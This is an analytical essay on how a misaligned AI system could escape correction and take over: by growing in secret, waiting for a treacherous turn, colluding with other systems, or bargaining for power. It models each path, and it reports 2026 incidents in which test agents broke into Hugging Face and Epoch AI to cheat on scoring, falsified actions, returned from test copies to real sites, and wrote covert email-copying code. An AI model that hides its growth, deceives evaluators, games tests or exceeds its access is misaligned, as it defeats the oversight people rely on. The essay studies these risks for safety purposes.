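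These objections weaken the cases as evidence that a small force can defeat a large one by itself, but they don't make the cases much more reassuring. The people of Tlaxcala had their own reasons for helping Cortés and probably didn't expect the Spanish to end up ruling everyone. A government or company might similarly use a misaligned system to defeat a rival without realising it was helping a more dangerous opponent.

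Suppose two rival groups have 50 and 48 units of power, and a misaligned system has 5. If the larger side usually wins, the system can decide the outcome by joining the group with 48. But after the victory, its ally is still almost ten times as strong. To overtake its ally, the system would have to keep much of what it won, or the war would have to weaken the ally too. Spain could send more soldiers and settlers to the Americas after its first victories, but a misaligned system could run more copies of itself only if its allies let it use the computers.

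### Growth against correction

Correction means that people notice misaligned power-seeking and reverse or contain it. Carlsmith argues in section 6.4 of his report that a successful correction could lead to more corrections, through what he calls corrective feedback loops. After an AI system stole money or took over some infrastructure, companies might recall similar products, governments might pass new laws, and countries might agree on limits. A frightening enough incident might even lead to a worldwide ban on certain automated systems, which would have seemed impossible before.

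People sometimes give up a useful or profitable technology even when competition gives them a reason to pursue it. Accidents at nuclear power stations led countries such as the United States to build far fewer of them, perhaps fewer than they should have. Carlsmith thinks that someone in 1950 would have expected more countries to have nuclear weapons by 2021 than did. Countries have also largely avoided human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons.

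A simple model can show how a corrective loop competes with a system's growth. Let P be the system's power, g its growth rate without opposition, and c the share of its power that people take away each month. Suppose c starts at zero and rises faster when the system is more powerful, because it does more visible damage:

dP/dt = (g − c)P

dc/dt = qP

Here q measures how strongly people respond. The system grows until c reaches g and then shrinks. If it has power P₀ when people start to respond, it reaches a peak of

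P₀ + g²/(2q)

Suppose that for every $1 million the system has, people raise the share they take by 0.1 percentage points each month. The first row shows the result if the system grows by 20% a month and people start to respond when it has almost nothing, and each of the others changes one assumption:

| Situation | Peak |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $20 million |
| System grows by 40% a month | $80 million |
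| People respond half as strongly | $40 million |
| Nobody responds until the system has $500 million | $520 million |

Doubling the growth rate quadruples the peak, so people would have to respond four times as strongly to keep the peak the same. Responding late raises the peak the most. If people start responding only when the system has $500 million, they stop its growth in less than a month, but its peak wealth is still 26 times that in the first row. Humans regain control in this model only if they can still act at the peak, because a system that could block their response before then would never start to shrink.

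Carlsmith expects weaker systems to be caught more often, which would give people what he calls warning shots. If an AI system lied to its developers or broke out of a test environment, that would be evidence that their training methods didn't work well. Warning shots are more useful if they come early, because the systems are easier to control then and people have more time to learn from what happened.

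More capable systems might give fewer warnings even if their goals were no better, because they could predict more accurately which attempts humans would catch and avoid those. People might conclude that a lack of intelligence had caused the earlier failures and that the problem had gone away. In the model, this would raise P₀, because the system would be larger when people started to respond.

A correction can also fix the behaviour people saw without fixing the goal that caused it. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it might learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. In that case, stopping one misaligned system would make the next one harder to notice.

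Someone who notices a problem may still have to convince other people. Skaperdas and Vaidya adapt their formula to contests of persuasion, in which the result depends on effort, on how much easier the truth is to prove, and on what the judge believed beforehand. Suppose an engineer wants a manager to shut down a dangerous AI system. The evidence makes the engineer's case three times as easy to argue, but the manager initially thinks the system is four times as likely to be safe as dangerous. If m is 1 and both sides put in equal effort, the engineer has about a 43% chance of persuading the manager. If the system puts in twice as much effort as the engineer, the chance falls to about 27%. The manager could remove much of this advantage by requiring the system to be off during the discussion.

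Carlsmith adds that the extra resources needed to make AI safe, sometimes called an "alignment tax", could put people who use safe AI to correct misaligned systems at a disadvantage.

People don't have to win every contest, though. A system that grows slowly and leaves evidence behind might face hundreds of attempts to find it. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, all 200 of 200 attempts would fail only about 2% of the time. The outcome depends on whether the attempts are independent or the same trick defeats all of them.

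### AI systems that take sides

Carlsmith expects that people will be able to use AI systems to detect and resist other AI systems. These could include specialised systems that don't make long-term plans, and general ones that behave well in the situations where people use them, even if their goals aren't perfect. Humans would also have far more computers to run these systems on than misaligned AI systems would, at least at first.

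Even a misaligned system might help humans against another one. The two could have incompatible goals, so a victory for either could be as bad for the other as a victory for humans. Suppose two systems could try to take over together and share a prize worth 100 equally. If the plan had a 10% chance of success, each would expect to get 5, so each would do better by reporting the plan if humans offered a reward worth 6. But if the chance rose to 30%, each would expect 15, and a reward of 6 would no longer be enough. Informers are therefore most useful while misaligned systems are weak, and humans would need to offer larger rewards as the systems became stronger. Humans would also have to keep their promises, because if they shut down every system that confessed to having the wrong goals, other systems would have little reason to come forward.

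Large conspiracies among different systems would be fragile. If each of 20 systems independently had a 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them would stay silent is only about 36%. Copies of one model are less independent. If they reason in the same way, they may all report the plan or all stay silent.

Carlsmith also considers whether AI systems with fairly different objectives might cooperate against humans. Each would gain if humans could no longer switch AI systems off. But they would need to divide the gains afterwards, and each might worry that the others would betray it, as one agent did in Andon Labs' vending competition. More capable systems might be able to make binding promises, perhaps by inspecting one another's code or by building a new system together to carry out the agreement. Humans would have trouble joining such an agreement because nobody can inspect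 a human brain in the same way.

Conflict among AI systems wouldn't necessarily help humans. If two misaligned systems fought for control of the same data centres and power stations, people who depended on those facilities could lose electricity and water whichever system won.

### Sharing power

Humans might decide that defeating a misaligned system would do too much damage to be worthwhile. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system has made so many backup copies that people would have to shut down the internet or destroy every computer to get rid of it. In another, the system controls weapons that would make a long conflict extremely destructive. Humans might then let the system keep some of its power, perhaps within a limited area, if it left the rest to them. Carlsmith thinks the situation would already be dire by this point.

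Both sides could gain from such an agreement, since weapons and wars use up resources the two sides could otherwise share. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that caring about the future can give people more reason to fight, because a victory now would benefit them in every later year.

Suppose humans and a misaligned system compete for output worth 100 a year, and each spends 25 a year on weapons. If they split the output evenly, each has 25 left after buying weapons. If they go to war, the fighting destroys 40 in the first year and the winner takes the remaining 60. In later years the winner gets all 100 and needs no weapons. With an even chance of winning, each side can expect 30 from the first year of a war, or 5 after buying weapons, and 50 from each later year. Settling is therefore better over one year, by 25 to 5, but war is better over two, by 55 to 50. The argument applies equally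 to humans, but they might be less willing to gamble with everyone's lives.

Trade could make peace more attractive. If humans and the system could produce 200 a year by working together, each would have 75 left after paying for weapons. If the winner of a war could produce only 100 a year alone, war would then be the worse choice over any number of years. But trade would protect humans only while the system needed them, and the gain from trade would shrink as the system learned to do their work itself.

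In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose starting such trade by giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They argue that if AI systems have no rights, humans and AI are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to attack first. A system that could earn money openly would have something to lose by fighting. The shop's system, for example, might prefer a legal salary to a secret account that an accountant could find at any time.

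Legal rights could also help a misaligned system accumulate power. It could invest openly, protect its money through the courts, and slowly increase its wealth relative to humans who spent more of their income. Governments could tax its wealth or limit how many computers it owned, but the system would have a reason to oppose both measures and could use its legal property to pay lobbyists.

A more basic difficulty is that the balance of power can change after the agreement. Suppose the system has a 10% chance of winning a war today but would have a 50% chance in five years. It might accept 10% of output now and demand half once it was strong enough. If humans expected this, they would have a reason to attack immediately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that the danger of preventive war between countries is greatest when a country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate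 its rivals. The misaligned system's best response might be to hide how fast it was growing, which would make its promises even harder to trust.

An agreement could instead limit what makes each side stronger. Humans might offer the system a fixed amount of computing power for a long time if it ran only on computers they could inspect and switch off. If they could inspect and switch off every computer it used, they would already have most of the control they needed, and the system would have to trust them to keep the computers on. If it had hidden copies elsewhere, inspectors would miss the part of its power that was still growing.

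## From a small start to a point of no return

A misaligned AI system that starts with little power is easy to stop, because it may depend on a single account or computer that somebody can shut off. It could get past this stage by growing in secret until humans could no longer stop it. It could also behave well and wait until people had given it enough power. Or many systems could each take a little power, without coordinating, until humans had lost control.

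### Growing in secret

To grow in secret, a system has to keep gaining power without people finding and removing it. This gets harder as it grows, because more copies leave more evidence. Suppose a system doubles its number of copies every month, and each copy has a 0.01% chance each month of giving them all away:

| Number of copies | Chance of reaching it unnoticed |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 90% |
| 16,384 | 19% |
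| 131,072 | 0.0002% |

The system is fairly safe from detection while it is small, but each doubling adds about as much risk as all the earlier ones combined. Faster growth would lower the risk because the copies would have less time to make a mistake. If their number instead doubled only every three months, the chance of reaching 16,384 copies unnoticed would fall from 19% to less than 1%.

A system could avoid some of this risk by seeking power that doesn't require many copies, such as the trust of one senior manager. It might also survive discovery if people couldn't find every copy. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to URIBurner's summary of the results, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments (copies running without permission),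 but couldn't have made them very robust against people actively trying to shut them down.

A system that depended on an accelerating loop to gain power would also have to start above the loop's threshold. Below that threshold, it would lose power faster than it gained it.

### A small edge in one area

A system might not need to be better than humans at everything to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kaj Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a small edge in one crucial ability might be enough if attack is easier than defence in that area. His example is biological warfare, because containing a disease can cost far more than releasing one. He quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who thinks attackers usually benefit from new technology first, since laws and bureaucracy don't hold them back. But Schneier adds that society mostly still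 wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to destroy it, and he asks whether this will stay true as technology advances.

An attack that destroyed human society could also cut off the system's own electricity, so Sotala expects a system to need some ability to rebuild afterwards. This need gives humans some protection while they run the power stations, but a commenter on his essay points out that automation will make it easier for an AI to survive without them. But a system that expected humans to shut it down soon might attack without knowing whether it could survive, so trying to stop a dangerous system could provoke an attack.

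How capable a system must be to take over depends partly on its goals. A system whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi might accept any amount of harm to people. One whose goal was for the people alive today to be happy would have to take over without killing many of them, which is probably harder.

Sotala later used the term "major strategic advantage" to mean that a system has enough power to cause a catastrophe, even if it couldn't dominate the world. Such a system might win concessions by making threats, but humans would still have a chance to recover and fight back.

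These arguments reduce how much power a system needs, but they don't explain how it would get that power. A system with $1,000 in an unwatched account is still far from having an edge over the best human defenders, who would have AI too.

### Waiting for the right moment

A system might do better by waiting than by trying to grow in secret. In what Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", an AI system behaves well while it is weak, then turns against humans once it is strong enough to succeed. Until then, its long record of good behaviour looks the same as that of a safe system.

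Carlsmith expects a sophisticated system to understand what its developers are looking for when they test it. If it has long-term goals, it has a reason to show them that, because being deployed would give it more influence. Developers may learn to catch simple systems that deceive them, as adults learn to spot children's lies, but they might still fail to catch a system that was much better at deception than they were.

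Waiting has a cost, because developers might replace the system or change its goals. Suppose an attempt to take over has a 10% chance of success today, and this rises by 10 percentage points each year as people give the system more authority. Each year, there is also a 15% chance that developers replace it:

| Years of waiting | Chance that it is still in place | Chance that the attempt works | Overall chance |
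|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 72% | 30% | 22% |
| 5 | 44% | 60% | 27% |
| 8 | 27% | 90% | 25% |

The system does best to wait five years. If developers had a 60% chance of replacing it each year, even one year of waiting would lower its overall chance of success from 10% to 8%. It would then do best to act immediately, and humans would stop it nine times out of ten. Replacing systems often could therefore make misaligned ones reveal themselves while they are still weak. This works only if the replacement has different goals, because a system loses little by waiting if its replacement shares its goals.

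The plan also requires great self-control. The system has to behave well whenever people might be watching, and its goals have to survive any further training. It is also likely to have many copies, any of which could misjudge the moment. If 500 copies each had a 0.5% chance of acting too early in a given year, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would. People might then understand what the others were waiting for, although they could also treat it as an isolated fault.

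### Many systems without a plan

Humans could also lose control to many systems that each do limited harm, even if the systems act independently. Suppose a country's investigators can resolve 100 incidents a month in which AI systems have taken money, data or authority. If there are 50 incidents in the first month and the number rises by 10% a month, the investigators fall behind in the ninth month and have about 2,250 unresolved cases after two years.

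This leads to a point of no return only if the systems gain power faster than people can take it back and some of the losses become permanent. It helps that people can sometimes deal with many cases at once. If most of the 2,250 cases involved the same model, its developer could withdraw it in a day, provided the country could manage without it. That shortcut would not be available if the cases involved hundreds of different models with different faults.

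*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the others. A harmful event, its spread, people's failure to stop it and their failure to recover each need a separate explanation. Safeguards may still be more than sufficient even if AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, and they may already be inadequate even if that gap has stopped growing.

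### Why warnings might not be enough

Carlsmith expects weaker systems to give people warning shots before any serious attempt to take over. He quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't keep building systems that fail in the same way.

Carlsmith considers it too optimistic to rely on this. People can recognise a problem without knowing how to solve it.

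Warnings might also stop before anyone has solved the problem. A system needs some understanding of the world to see why power would be useful. Carlsmith suggests that much the same understanding would let it see that people might catch it. If systems come to see both at about the same time, the period in which they make clumsy attempts to gain power could be very short or never occur, even if AI progress in general is gradual.

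Finally, some developers might ignore the warnings, either because they think the risk is lower than others do or because they are willing to accept it for profit or power. Carlsmith imagines a point when nearly all cautious developers know that certain systems are dangerous but can't prevent others from using them.

All three problems arise after people have recognised a warning, but in 2026 some of the people who saw the first signs of trouble at OpenAI didn't realise how important those signs were.

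### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

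The agents' motive seems to have been modest. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to cheat, and they appear to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had the answer they needed but kept going because they believed the scoring would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

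The events leading up to the attack began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others for a missing file. From then on, agents repeatedly used what they had gained to gain more:

| Period | How gains led to further gains | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May to 5 July | Shared notes helped agents reach the internet, and agents later took control of an internal server | The server failed, and OpenAI took it offline |
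| 8 to 13 July | Shared passwords and tools helped agents break into dozens of Hugging Face's servers | Many test runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off access |
| 13 to 20 July | Keys left behind by earlier agents let agents running on another model regain control inside OpenAI | A security alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |

The second period shows how quickly such gains can build on one another. OpenAI reports that in under 13 hours the agents went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several groups of computers. METR also found that agents working together achieved things that even a long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

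This is good evidence that AI agents can turn information into access, and access into more access, from a very small start. But the agents depended on OpenAI for the computers that ran their models. More agents joined on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI started more test runs, so the growth in their numbers wasn't self-reinforcing. Early on 12 July, many of the runs ended, including those of the agents that had coordinated the attack, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR doesn't know why the runs ended.

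The tests also lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In later tests with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. METR's account is also limited, because its investigators worked at OpenAI for only six days and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR warns that the agents may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated.

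The incident doesn't look like a treacherous turn. The agents tried to deceive the automated scoring, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained falsified actions, all of which seemed to be small tests. But the agents left their reasoning where people could read it, and some refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. A system waiting for a better opportunity would have avoided this much attention, so the incident is little evidence either way about whether such systems exist.

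Training may have made the problem worse. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier message board was in use. OpenAI found that, over the course of one training run that contributed to the model, agents tried to get around their restrictions more often, and that training then reinforced this behaviour. This kind of feedback loop doesn't require any agent to plan ahead, because successful cheating by some agents shapes the behaviour of later ones.

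### How people responded

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. One team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents in a test but decided they didn't need to stop the test. After the server failed in July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents had found new ones by the next day.

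OpenAI acted much faster after the alert on 19 July. It began stopping the tests the same day, and by 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work with the family of internal research models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, it found another version from that family still running. A company that can take ten days to find every version on its own computers would probably take much longer to find copies hidden on other people's.

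Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell described these events as a "significant loss of control". A United Nations scientific panel uses that term for when humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Part of what happened in July fits that definition, but a point of no return also requires the loss to be permanent, and OpenAI regained control.

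OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training of its latest models and delayed its largest planned training run. It also now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning when they train or take tests with access to tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. This test favors the monitoring because OpenAI already knew what had happened.

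Several AI companies have had this problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had described similar cases of agents escaping test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR also refers to incidents in which other companies' agents improvised message boards, including one UK AISI reported from its own tests.

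The incidents continued after the first round of changes. By late September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for a second time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had kept testing even though it knew its safeguards were inadequate. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the lawsuit mentions at least 80 cases in which agents had acted outside their limits. OpenAI disputes the allegations.

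In another incident in October, an outside research company, Trajectory Labs, asked AI agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that about 40 agents searched Epoch AI's website for confidential information, including administrators' passwords. Epoch AI noticed and set up a way for the agents to message its staff. Over three hours, the agents sent 487 messages and made more than 36,000 requests to a test page.

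An agent can try the same thing thousands of times through persistence, without a feedback loop. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real one, which is more worrying. If agents can tell a test from reality, their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that they are safe.

A correction can also cause a new problem. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company thinks the behaviour might have come from training the model to resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI reads.

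OpenAI's pauses show that a company will sometimes make large sacrifices after a warning, which is evidence against Carlsmith's most pessimistic scenario. But one company's pause doesn't restrain the others, and OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes Amodei's September warning that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months by using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A botnet could give agents the computing power they lacked in July. However, most ordinary computers are too weak to run a leading AI model, so the agents would also need to control many that are powerful enough and keep their owners from switching them off.

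People might also mistake ordinary failures for warnings. In November, technical problems disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and US air traffic. The US Secretary of Homeland Security said a contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators and the companies blamed causes such as a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, and that nobody had found evidence of malicious AI. After enough false alarms, people might respond more slowly to a real warning.
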